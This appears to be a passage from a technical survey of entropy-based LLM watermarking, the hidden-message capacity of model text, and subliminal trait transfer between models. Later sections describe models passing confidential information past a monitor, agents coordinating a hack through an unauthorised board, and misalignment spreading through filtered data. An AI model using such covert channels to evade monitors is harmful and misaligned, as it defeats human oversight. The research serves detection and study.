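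Using a smaller model to compute the entropies is less of a problem if it closely resembles the model that wrote the text. When Lee and colleagues generated code with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and computed the entropies with the 7-billion-parameter one, detection declined only slightly. They suggest this worked because Meta trained both models on the same data.

Liu and Bu (2024), in *Adaptive Text Watermark for Large Language Models*, avoid the mismatch between generation and detection by measuring entropy both times with a separate small model, such as GPT-2, that reads only the generated text and not the prompt. If the text hasn't been edited, the two measurements agree, so the detector can identify which tokens the generator marked. Liu and Bu also use a neural network to derive the green list from the meaning of the preceding text, and they multiply the green tokens' scores instead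 of adding a constant to them.

On news text of about 200 tokens, generated by Meta's OPT-6.7B and then paraphrased by GPT-3.5, the method had a detection score of 0.981, compared with 0.874 for an ordinary green list and 0.847 for SWEET. Tests that added one component at a time suggest that the entropy gate did not contribute to this result. A green list that never changes scored 0.964. The score was 0.962 after adding the gate and 0.960 after also adding the meaning-based list. Only the multiplication of scores raised it, to 0.981.

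On news text, the gate improved the quality of the text, as measured by how predictable it was to another language model. In the complete method, marking only 55% of the tokens gave a detection score of 0.972 after paraphrasing, almost the same as the 0.978 from marking all of them.

A small model run without the prompt may compute high entropy for a token where the writing model's entropy is low. This doesn't hurt detection, but the gate no longer shields that token from the watermark. The lost protection probably matters more for code than for the news and long answers that Liu and Bu tested.

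*Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an entropy predictor specifically for code. The predictor combines a small text-embedding model with a simple neural network and has 130 million parameters, compared with StarCoder's 15.5 billion. It predicts only whether the next token's entropy is above or below a threshold, because predicting the exact entropy proved difficult. The method also searches automatically for a suitable threshold for each text.

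| Method | Model used for entropy | HumanEval: pass | HumanEval: detected | MBPP: pass | MBPP: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary green list | None | 25.3% | 65.2% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| SWEET | StarCoder, 15.5 billion | 30.1% | 78.9% | 32.2% | 53.6% |
| SWEET | StarCoder, 1 billion | 25.3% | 61.5% | 29.3% | 48.7% |
| Invisible Entropy | Predictor, 130 million | 29.4% | 78.7% | 30.1% | 53.4% |

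The predictor detected almost exactly as many programs as SWEET did with the full model, again at a false positive rate below 5%. Gu and colleagues trained it on MBPP, so the HumanEval result is better evidence that it works on new problems, although both benchmarks contain short Python tasks. On MBPP, the ordinary green list detected more programs than either selective method, but far fewer of its programs worked.

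### Text that mixes code and prose

One entropy threshold rarely suits every kind of text. In code, a threshold low enough to mark plenty of tokens also lets the watermark interfere with the code, and raising it to prevent this may leave too few marked tokens for detection. Coding assistants now write code, comments and explanations in the same answer. *CATMARK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the threshold to the context as the model writes.

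Their program sets its own entropy thresholds, so nobody has to choose one for each task. It groups positions with similar next-token probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, and records the entropies in each group. It then sets each group's threshold so that a share e^(−H) of the recorded entropies is at or below it, where H is the group's average entropy. If the average is 0.1 (probably in nats), that share is 90%, so the program marks only about the top 10% of positions. If the average is 1, it marks about 63%.

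Zhang and colleagues tested this with two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. One task was to write a program and then comment on every line, and another was to solve mathematics problems with explanations. Detection again allowed 5% false positives.

| Method | HumanEval programs that pass | Detected | Correct mathematics answers | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary green list | 74.4% | 21.3% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
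| SWEET, threshold 0.6 | 81.1% | 67.7% | 70.0% | 96.6% |
| SWEET, threshold 1.2 | 82.3% | 43.9% | 69.4% | 79.8% |
| EWD | 74.6% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 99.0% |
| CATMark | 82.3% | 82.9% | 71.6% | 99.0% |

CATMark matches the code quality of SWEET at its higher threshold and the detection rate of EWD, roughly as its design would suggest. Its detector can't reconstruct the groups, so it sets one threshold for the whole text and weights the remaining tokens by entropy, much as EWD does. The comparison leaves out SWEET's marking with EWD's weights, a simpler combination that would show how much the grouping contributes. CATMark also still needs the model that wrote the text, because its detector uses that model to compute entropy.

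### Choosing positions by grammar

A watermark can be sparse without measuring entropy. In *Less is More: Sparse Watermarking in LLMs with Enhanced Text Quality*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2024) mark only the token that follows a particular part of speech, such as a verb, a noun or a determiner ("the", "a", "this"). The detector needs the key and a program that labels parts of speech, but no language model. The method may work partly because a word's part of speech roughly indicates how uncertain the next word is. Many different words can follow "the", for example.

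Because so few tokens are marked, each has to provide more evidence. The model must choose from a green list that contains only 5% of the eligible vocabulary. Without the watermark, four of these tokens in a row would all be green by chance only about 6 times in a million. With a green list of half the vocabulary, equally strong evidence would take 17 or 18 tokens, all of them green.

Hoang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer questions and summarise documents, making every watermark strong enough to be detected in at least 99% of texts. They measured quality by how closely the wording matched reference answers. On questions, marking only the tokens after determiners lowered this score by 11%, while four watermarks that mark every token lowered it by 22% to 47%. However, three of those four used a δ of 10 or 15, far above the usual 2. An ordinary green list can already be detected in nearly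 all 200-token news texts at δ = 2, so it might have scored much better with a lower setting.

Forcing a choice from such a short list also changes the model's distribution a lot at each marked token. If the list holds 5% of the model's probability, the KL divergence is log₂(20), or 4.3 bits, about nine times the divergence from adding δ = 2 where half the probability is green. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked what the marketing representative in a meeting thought of buttons on a remote control. The unwatermarked answer began with "the Marketing person", but the version with marks after determiners attributed the opinions to "the design manager" and "the Designer". The sentence was fluent, but the watermark had probably changed who was speaking.

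A program's structure can guide a watermark in a similar way. *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, to find components that can be replaced. Kim, Park and Han (2026) report in *Marking Code Without Breaking It* that their STONE watermark preserved correctness and remained detectable in Python, C++ and Java.

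### When many small choices add up

Small amounts of entropy can add up across predictable tokens, which every method that selects tokens by entropy treats as contributing little. If each of the 20 tokens in a translated sentence has an entropy of 0.1 bits, the whole sentence has 2 bits, as much as an even choice among four complete translations, but SWEET would mark none of its tokens.

This is the strongest part of Le and colleagues' objection that token-by-token methods miss much of the entropy of whole sentences. A gate acts on one token at a time, so it can't combine the small choices. An ordinary green list doesn't use them well either, because the evidence from each choice grows roughly with the square of its entropy. Ten choices of 0.1 bits provide only about a tenth as much evidence as one choice of 1 bit.

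In their experiments, SWEET detected 30% of watermarked German-to-English translations, while the ordinary green list detected 37%. SWEET detected half of the watermarked summaries, but nearly half of the texts it flagged were written by people. Detection was also poor on longer translations. With eight to ten sentences and a 1% false positive rate, SWEET detected 10% and the ordinary green list 11%.

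SeqMark, their whole-sentence method, detected all of these longer translations. SemStamp, an earlier method that also chooses sentences by meaning, tended to accept or reject all good translations of a sentence together, because they mean nearly the same thing. SeqMark avoids this by representing the meaning of each of its 50 sampled sentences as a list of numbers and subtracting the average, so that the key sorts the sentences only by how they differ.

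SeqMark also did well on code, detecting 86% of marked MBPP programs compared with 62% for SWEET. Both kept the pass rate within a percentage point of the unwatermarked model's. However, 24% of SeqMark's flags were wrong, compared with 20.5% of SWEET's.

But SeqMark's detector is even more demanding than SWEET's, because it needs the model and the prompt and has to reproduce the same 50 sampled sentences. A faster version uses a network trained to predict their average from the prompt. On a set of translations, this lowered the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.71, still better than the ordinary green list's 0.48.

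### Short and edited texts

Skipping predictable tokens helps most with code, where it prevents errors and removes a lot of chance variation. In long prose, the ordinary green list provides plenty of evidence, so the main benefit is a modest improvement in quality. In short or edited texts, skipping can leave too few marked tokens to detect the watermark reliably.

If uncertain tokens are green 88% of the time, the detector needs about 28 of them for an expected z-score of 4. A 57-token program in which a fifth of the tokens are uncertain has only 11. Even if all 11 were green, the z-score would be only 3.3. An operator can use a smaller green list, which reduces quality more per token, or accept more false alarms. Most of the code results above reflect the second option, with a false positive rate of up to 5%.

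Editing is a particular threat because the tokens easiest for the watermark to change are often the easiest for a person to change too. Lee and colleagues gave the variables in 273 watermarked programs random new names, which doesn't affect how a program runs. When they renamed every variable, SWEET's detection score fell to about 0.8, because variable names make up a large share of the uncertain tokens in code. SWEET still did better than the other watermarks they tested.

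Edits can also change the entropies that the detector computes for later tokens, so it may score unmarked tokens and skip marked ones. In prose, this can cancel the advantage of selecting tokens. Lu and colleagues translated watermarked news text into French and back. At a 5% false positive rate, the ordinary detector then found 95.0% of the texts, EWD 94.2% and SWEET's detector 93.0%.

The grammar-based watermark had a similar weakness. When Hoang and colleagues replaced half the words with synonyms, detection fell to between 68% and 78%, depending on the part of speech. Detection was still 92% for SelfHash, a green-list method that marks every token, though it damaged the original text much more. Paraphrasing with a specialised model reduced detection to 54% for marks placed after verbs or nouns, but only to 74% for marks after determiners, almost the same as SelfHash's 75%.

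## How much hidden information can a model's text carry?

A watermark amounts to a one-bit message, since the key holder learns from it only whether a text came from the marked model. Steganography uses the same uncertain tokens to send longer messages. Its capacity, usually given in hidden bits per token, depends on the model's entropy and on how closely the text must match the model's ordinary output.

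### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard scenario for hidden messages in 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and will stop the exchange if anything looks suspicious. Encryption alone would look suspicious, so they have to hide the plan in a letter that looks innocent. In the modern version, a language model writes the letter, and Alice and Bob have agreed on a secret key beforehand.

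Researchers use two standard definitions of a safe letter. Christian Cachin's 1998 definition uses the KL divergence between the distributions of ordinary texts and texts with a hidden message, measured over whole texts instead of single tokens. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and the system is perfectly secure, meaning that no test can do better than guessing, however much computing power the warden has. Any larger divergence gives the warden evidence that can accumulate over the text. For example, 0.01 bits per token adds up to 5 bits over 500 tokens, which on average shifts the odds by a factor of 32 towards the right answer for a warden who knows both distributions.

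Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proposed a less strict definition in 2002, which considers only wardens with realistic computing power. The warden knows the method and the model but not the key, and may even choose the hidden messages. The system is secure if every efficient test flags ordinary texts and texts with hidden messages at almost the same rate. The difference between the rates must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other fixed positive power of 1/λ as the key length λ grows. Christ and colleagues apply much the same standard to undetectable watermarks.

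Researchers moved to the second definition because perfect security is hard to achieve, according to *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Practical systems stretch a short key into a long series of numbers that only look random. Pang and Bai (2026) show why this can be enough in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*. With truly random numbers, each token in their system would be an ordinary draw from the model. A warden who could detect the hidden message could therefore distinguish the stretched key from truly random numbers, which cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can do.

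In work on language models, "ordinary text" usually means text from the same model. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, consider this definition unrealistic when the warden expects human writing. Text can match the model's distribution perfectly and still not read as if a person wrote it. They also note that in current experiments the text often breaks off as soon as the hidden message is complete, which would look odd to any reader.

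### Why entropy is the ceiling

A sampler uses random numbers to choose between likely tokens. A well-encrypted message looks like random bits to anyone without the key, so it can replace those numbers without changing any token's probability. A 50/50 choice uses one random bit on average and can therefore carry one bit of the message, while a token that is certain uses no random bits and can't carry any.

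Entropy limits every method that keeps the distribution unchanged. With a given key, different messages must produce different texts, or Bob could not tell the messages apart. The text must therefore hold at least as much information as the message:

average hidden bits ≤ entropy of the text = sum of the average token entropies

If the text's distribution is the model's own, its entropy is also the model's own, and no clever encoding can increase it. For 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 bits, the limit is

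500 × 0.5 = 250 bits

or about 31 bytes, enough for 31 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. Most of this capacity lies in the minority of uncertain tokens.

At the same rate, a 128-bit encryption key would need at least 256 tokens, and a one-megabyte file about 16 million. But if Alice and Bob have agreed on a list of 1,000 possible messages, sending one takes only 10 bits, or 20 tokens. Low capacity is therefore a serious obstacle to smuggling out documents but not to sending short signals.

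The ceiling is an average over many texts, so a text with more surprisal than average may hold a longer message. A sender can also exceed the model's entropy by changing the distribution, at the risk of detection. But if a warden can replay the sampler's random numbers, the sender may be able to hide less information than the entropy would otherwise allow.

### Guaranteed rates at low entropy

A method may waste much of the available entropy. Pang and Bai compare the minimum rates that researchers have proved for several methods. In the table, H is the average token entropy in bits, and a dash means that the formula gives zero or less, so it guarantees no positive rate.

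| Method | Guaranteed bits per token | H = 0.5 | H = 1 | H = 1.5 | H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | H/2 − 1/2 | – | – | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Group | H − log₂(1 + H ln 2) − 0.0861 | – | 0.15 | 0.39 | 1.29 |
| Shimmer | 2H/3 − 1/5 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| List decoding | H − √(λ/2^N)/ln 2 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 2.99 |

The list-decoding formula is for long messages. N limits how many candidate messages the receiver keeps in memory, and λ here sets the allowed chance of failure. The figures assume N = 20, or about a million candidates, and λ = 14, or a failure chance of about one in a million.

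Meteor no longer guarantees any hidden capacity when entropy falls to 1 bit per token. Group's guarantee disappears at about 0.56 bits and Shimmer's at 0.3. A fifth method, Discop, guarantees a capacity equal to the surprisal of the most likely token. That is the full 1 bit available in a 50/50 choice, but only 0.03 of the 0.14 bits available in a 98/2 choice.

The losses at low entropy come largely from decoding each token separately, as Meteor, Group and Discop do. If a token has a probability of 90%, about 90% of the possible messages lead to it. When Bob sees that token, he can rule out the other 10%, which gives him 0.15 bits of information but usually doesn't determine any single bit of the message. Meteor, Group and Discop discard this partial information. Shimmer and list decoding carry it over to the next token, so many small amounts can add up to whole bits.

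Meteor can hide information even when its formula gives zero for the average entropy. Suppose that 100 of the 500 tokens have an entropy of 2.5 bits each and the rest have none. The average is still 0.5 bits, so the formula guarantees nothing. Applied to each uncertain token separately, the formula gives 0.75 bits per token, or 75 bits in total. Uneven entropy therefore helps a method that decodes one token at a time, although in the worst case the method still wastes 70% of the capacity in this example.

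### Measured rates

Pang and Bai measured the actual rates with three open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters. Each model answered ordinary user prompts in up to 800 tokens, sampling from its full vocabulary at temperature 1. With ordinary random sampling, the average entropy was 0.62 bits per token for Llama 3, 0.82 for Mistral and 1.56 for Qwen2. Utilisation is the share of the text's total surprisal that the method turned into hidden bits.

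| Method | Llama 3, bits per token | Utilisation | Mistral, bits per token | Utilisation | Qwen2, bits per token | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discop | 0.34 | 48% | 0.41 | 40% | 0.74 | 44% |
| Meteor | 0.36 | 54% | 0.60 | 63% | 0.96 | 59% |
| Group | 0.44 | 58% | 0.65 | 59% | 1.09 | 62% |
| Shimmer | 0.57 | 72% | 0.64 | 78% | 1.15 | 84% |
| SparSamp | 0.63 | 93% | 0.81 | 87% | 1.36 | 91% |
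| List decoding | 0.67 | 99% | 0.79 | 98% | 1.60 | 99% |

Meteor hid 0.36 bits per token in Llama 3's text, although its formula doesn't guarantee any hidden bits there. Some of the highest rates are slightly above the entropy measured with random sampling. They don't exceed the entropy limit, because each method produced its own set of texts, and some sets happened to have more entropy than others.

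At these rates, 500 tokens from Llama 3 would hide about 21 bytes with Discop and 42 with list decoding. With Qwen2, list decoding would hide about 100 bytes. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of method.

Pang and Bai also trained a classifier to recognise the texts with hidden messages. Its F1 scores averaged between 50% and 55%, close to what guessing would give when half the texts contain a message. This is weak evidence of security because a better classifier might succeed, so the proof matters more. The result does show that the methods had no obvious flaws in practice.

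Encoding methods have little room left to improve. Yan and colleagues report that another recent method, based on range coding, also uses about 100% of the entropy, although they divide the hidden bits by the sum of the token entropies instead of the surprisal of the tokens drawn. By either measure, hiding much more in the same number of tokens requires a model with more entropy or sampling that departs from the model's distribution.

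### How training lowers capacity

*A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) points out that although modern models write more varied and fluent text, their token predictions have less entropy, which limits how much hidden information the text can carry.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much of this reduction comes from alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They use the branching factor B, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average entropy:

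B = 2^H

with H in bits. A branching factor of 2 corresponds to 1 bit per token, and a factor of 1 means that the model has no choice at all.

They compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with the aligned versions, sampling 50 responses per prompt. Alignment typically cut the branching factor by 2 to 5 times. Because entropy is the logarithm of the branching factor, this removes 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The effect was largest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to 0.26, so the opening words of an aligned model's answer may carry almost no hidden information.

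In a separate test on story writing, Yang and colleagues measured a series of models after each stage of training. The models first learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then from comparisons between answers (preference training).

| Stage | Branching factor | Bits per token | Ceiling for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.05 | 2.02 | 1,009 bits |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.35 | 1.23 | 616 bits |
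| After preference training | 2.17 | 1.12 | 559 bits |

The conversions to bits are approximate because Yang and colleagues averaged the branching factor over prompts and their sampler left out the least likely tokens. Most of the entropy loss here came from the first stage, as it did in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, but preference training had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter version. A variant of preference training that repeatedly collects feedback on the model's latest answers preserved more of the entropy. The loss therefore depends on how a model was trained, so a developer can't predict it just from knowing that the model is aligned.

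The branching factor also tended to fall as a text went on, even when the prompt was a string of random characters, so a text twice as long will usually carry less than twice as much hidden information. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model's earlier text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Unexpected feedback from the environment also raised it in a simulated task, though less for heavily aligned models. An AI agent that keeps receiving surprising information may therefore have more room for a hidden message than one doing a routine job.

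### Temperature and length

Lowering the temperature also reduces capacity, mainly at tokens that were already predictable, so the remaining capacity is even more concentrated at the uncertain ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the entropy of a 98/2 choice falls from 0.14 bits to 0.005, while the entropy of a 60/40 choice falls only from 0.97 bits to 0.89. If the program always picks the most likely token, a method that leaves the output distribution unchanged can't hide anything, just as a Gumbel watermark can't mark such text.

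Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor on science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, a common setting for benchmarks. It ranged from 1.23 to 1.35 across six models, or about 0.30 to 0.43 bits per token. At that rate, 500 tokens can carry at most 19 to 27 bytes. Alignment made little difference at this temperature. Llama-3-70B's branching factor was 1.31 before alignment and 1.28 after.

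The lowest branching factor, 1.23, belonged to two models trained to write long chains of thought. At matched lengths and a temperature of 1, such models also had a lower branching factor than aligned models that answer directly, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. But they write much more, so their total entropy can still be high. At 0.30 bits per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would have about 3,000 bits of entropy, enough for 375 bytes.

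### When the receiver splits the text differently

The calculations so far assume that Bob sees the same tokens that Alice's model produced, but he normally receives only the text, which can often be split into tokens in more than one way. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives an example in which the model produces "nobody" as two tokens, "no" and "body", but the receiver's program reads it as one. From that point on, Bob computes the wrong probabilities, which can make the rest of the message unreadable.

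Yan and Murawaki generated 1,000 texts of each length with three models, converted them to plain text and split them into tokens again. They also measured how often the receiver failed to recover a 128-bit message when nobody corrected for the problem.

| Model and language | 100-token texts that split differently | 400-token texts that split differently | Failed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, English | 17.7% | 53.0% | about 10% |
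| Swallow, Japanese | 9.6% | 34.2% | about 5% |
| Qwen2.5, Chinese | 18.1% | 66.4% | about 7% |

Fewer than 0.5% of the tokens in these texts were affected, but a single affected token can ruin a message. The problem should be worse for models with low entropy, because they need longer texts to carry the same message. Yan and Murawaki mostly compared methods at 2 to 6 bits per token, where a 128-bit message fits into about 20 to 65 tokens. At 0.5 bits per token, the same message needs at least 256 tokens, and about a third of the English texts split differently at just 200 tokens.

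The ambiguity also lowers the maximum amount of information the text can carry. If a model is equally likely to write "nobody" as one token or as two, that choice has 1 bit of token entropy, but the reader sees the same word either way. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, prove that the limit is the entropy of the visible text. This is lower than the entropy of the token sequences whenever the same text could have come from different tokens, and equal to it otherwise.

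In practice, repairing the ambiguity can reduce capacity far more than the ambiguity itself does. An earlier method called SyncPool groups tokens that begin with the same characters, such as "mis" and "mistrust". Only the choice between groups contributes to the message. Alice and Bob use shared random numbers to choose within a group, which keeps the distribution unchanged but wastes the entropy of that choice. Look-ahead Sync, the method by Feng and colleagues, gives up only the choices that the receiver can't distinguish at that point.

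They tested both methods with Llama 3 8B, which continued film reviews, and Qwen2.5 7B, which continued short Chinese comments. The figures are hidden bits per token when Discop was used for encoding and the model chose among its 128 most likely tokens.

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity ignored | 2.82 | 2.53 |
| SyncPool | 0.95 | 1.88 |
| Look-ahead Sync | 2.66 | 2.38 |

SyncPool lost two thirds of the capacity in English, while Look-ahead Sync lost only about 6%. More candidates normally mean more entropy, but they also create larger groups. SyncPool's English rate rose from 1.36 to 1.63 bits when the number of candidates increased from 16 to 32, then fell to 0.95 at 128. Yan and colleagues report that its capacity drops to zero with the full vocabulary.

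Look-ahead Sync loses little because the way a word is split hardly affects what the model writes next. Its main drawback is the extra computation. In the English test, it called the model about 2.4 times for each token of the finished text.

Another approach deletes ambiguous candidates before choosing. One such method hid 2.92 bits per token in English, slightly more than when the ambiguity was ignored, but it changed the distribution and raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model, from 12 to 29. A warden with access to the model could use that difference to detect the message.

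Look-ahead Sync's English rate of 2.66 bits is more than four times the entropy that Pang and Bai measured for Llama 3, even though Feng and colleagues excluded most of the vocabulary. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. Feng and colleagues generated film reviews, which can continue in many ways, while Pang and Bai used ordinary requests in a chat format. Alignment may also explain some of the difference, if Feng and colleagues used the base model. A capacity figure for one kind of text is therefore a poor estimate of the capacity of another, even with models from the same family.

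Most of these methods also require Alice and Bob to run the same model on the same prompt and get exactly the same probabilities. Yan and colleagues note that hosted models can return different probabilities for identical prompts, which makes messages less reliable. Bai and colleagues' method removes part of this requirement, because the receiver needs only the key and the text. Its messages can also survive random replacement of a small part of the text, which would make messages from most of the other methods unreadable.

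## Can one AI instance pass hidden information to another?

Alice and Bob can use almost all of a text's entropy for their message because they control the sampler and can replace its random numbers with encrypted bits. Anyone else who controls the sampler can do the same, including an intruder who wants to smuggle out a model's weights through its replies. In each case, the text's entropy directly limits how much they can hide in it.

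A model that tries to pass information to another model has less control, because it can only shape the probabilities and can't choose the sampler's random numbers. Information can also pass between models unintentionally. A model's traits leave traces in the text it generates, and another model trained on that text can acquire those traits.

### When a model shapes its own probabilities

A model can reveal a secret only by making its probabilities depend on the secret. Suppose the secret is one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model gives "gray" a probability of 75% if the bit is 0, and "overcast" a probability of 75% if it is 1. The sampler picks the wrong word a quarter of the time, so the reader learns much less than one bit:

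information = H(secret unknown) − H(secret known) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

The model would need more than five such choices to send one bit, while Alice needs only one 50/50 choice.

H(secret unknown), the entropy for a reader who doesn't know the secret, still limits how much the token can carry. H(secret known) is the token entropy computed from the model's own probabilities, and here it measures only the noise from sampling. If the model always gave the matching word a probability of 100%, its own entropy would be zero, yet the token would carry the whole bit. The limit can also change, because a model that departs from its usual probabilities can create choices it would not normally have.

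Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of recent models learned to pass confidential information through ordinary-looking messages, even though the models were told not to and a monitor screened each message.

Agents can also coordinate through unauthorised channels. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared message board, without permission, to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved between July 7 and 13. The sandboxes should have kept the agents apart, so the board was primarily a failure of isolation. Closing such a board would stop the messages whatever their wording, but isolation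 can't stop agents from hiding information in the wording of messages they are allowed to exchange.

### Learning a preference for owls from numbers

Subliminal learning is the acquisition of a teacher model's trait by a student model from training data that doesn't mention the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published the main experiments in *Nature*. A typical one works as follows:

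1. The researchers instruct a model to prefer owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to generate sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and punctuation in the required format.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student, a copy of the original model without the owl instruction, on the remaining replies.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

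With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% to more than 60%. Training on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction had no comparable effect. Numbers from teachers with other favourite animals didn't make the student choose the owl more often, so the effect came from the teacher's specific preference.

Cloud and colleagues found that more serious traits can spread in the same way. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had this teacher model generate numbers and removed 34 with strong associations, such as 666 and 911. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. In another test, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed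 wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

These numbers affected the student only by changing its parameters. When Cloud and colleagues put the same data in the model's prompt instead of training on it, the model's preferences did not move towards the teacher's, so the numbers don't work like a message from Alice to Bob.

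They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and a small training step changes the teacher's parameters by Δ. For any input, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student then takes a small step to reduce its squared error in imitating the teacher, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

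Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher, even on inputs unrelated to the trait. If the student starts with different parameters, its J is also different, so the product is no longer a square and the overlap can be negative.

This argument covers small training steps, but real training takes many steps. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends it to longer training but tests the theory on small image classifiers. According to Nature Asia, the *Nature* study's researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the animal and tree preferences simplistic.

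The entropy ceiling does not rule out subliminal learning. A typical training set has 10,000 replies of about 40 tokens each, or about 400,000 tokens. Picking out one of 16 animals takes 4 bits, so the data needs to carry only one bit per 100,000 tokens.

### Measuring the signal

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the signal in a reply r by how much likelier the trait instruction makes it:

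gap(r) = log P(r | trait instruction) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction)

The average is over several neutral instructions. If the teacher follows the trait instruction when it generates the replies, the expected gap is

average KL(replies with trait instruction ‖ replies with neutral instruction)

By the definition of KL divergence, the expected gap is positive whenever the trait instruction changes the distribution of replies, although individual replies can have a negative gap.

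A very small change can add up over many replies. Suppose the trait instruction raises the probability of the digit 7 from 10% to 12% and lowers the probabilities of the other digits in proportion. The KL divergence is 0.003 bits per token, or 0.12 bits in a 40-token reply, which is far too little to notice. Over 10,000 replies, the total is about 1,200 bits.

The real gap is spread much less evenly across tokens. In replies from Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues added up the token gaps, ignoring their signs. The five largest in each reply made up, on average, 71% of the total for a teacher instructed to be malicious and 67% for one instructed to prefer owls. Picking the five largest values guarantees some concentration, but if the gaps followed a bell curve, the top five out of 40 would make up only about 30%. Because the calculation ignores signs, some of the five tokens may point away from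 the trait.

A single reply's gap only weakly predicted its effect on the student, with a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27 between the gap and the change after one training step on that reply. Liu and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.77 to 0.85, when they sorted the replies into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The effect on behaviour also depended on the model. With six groups of malicious replies, the two Qwen students trained on the largest gaps gave 36% and 41% misaligned answers, and the one trained on the smallest gaps gave none. Llama students showed little difference between groups.

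Selecting replies by gap can even give the student a preference that the teacher didn't have. Liu and colleagues had a Qwen teacher instructed to prefer cats generate all the numbers, then kept the one-sixth of them that an owl instruction would have made most likely, compared with instructions for other animals. A student trained on this subset named the owl in about 16% of answers, up from 1%. This was a single training run, and results elsewhere in the study varied a lot between runs, but it suggests that whoever selects the data can also determine what the student learns.

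### Does the signal depend on a few tokens?

Other evidence also points to a small number of tokens. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Schrodi and others, in which teacher models with different preferences generated data by always picking the most likely token. The datasets were nearly identical except at a few "divergence tokens", and excluding these from the student's training largely suppressed subliminal learning.

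In Weckbecker and colleagues' data, divergence tokens made up about 10% of the text and were the strongest signal overall for deciding which tokens to filter, but other tokens probably matter too. The researchers also ranked tokens with EK-FAC, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each token contributes to a chosen behaviour. For a preference for dogs in a Qwen model, training on only the top 10% of tokens by this ranking produced as strong a preference as training on all of them, even though that 10% included just 20% of the divergence tokens.

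Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the frequency of each number can be enough to transmit a biased teacher's preference. They counted the first numbers in the teacher's replies and built new sequences by drawing every number independently with those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on earlier numbers. The new sequences still transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. Similar changes in earlier work on instruction-tuned models had removed most of the effect. The signal may therefore be spread more widely in some models than in others.

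### Are the signal-carrying tokens the uncertain ones?

No one appears to have measured this directly. Doing so would require computing the teacher's token entropy at every position and comparing it with the gap or the locations of the divergence tokens.

The model is probably more uncertain than average at divergence tokens. An instruction can switch which token is most likely at a 52/48 choice by changing the odds by only about 8%, but at a 98/2 choice it has to change them by a factor of 49. A weak influence, such as a fondness for owls while writing numbers, will therefore mostly switch choices that were already close.

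A large gap is weaker evidence of high entropy. If an instruction raises a digit's probability from 0.1% to 1% and the sampler draws that digit, the gap is 3.3 bits, even if the model was almost certain of a different one. Entropy may also be a poor way to find the signal in this kind of data. In a list of supposedly random numbers, most digits are probably uncertain and most commas predictable, so an entropy gate would select most digits instead of the few that carry the signal.

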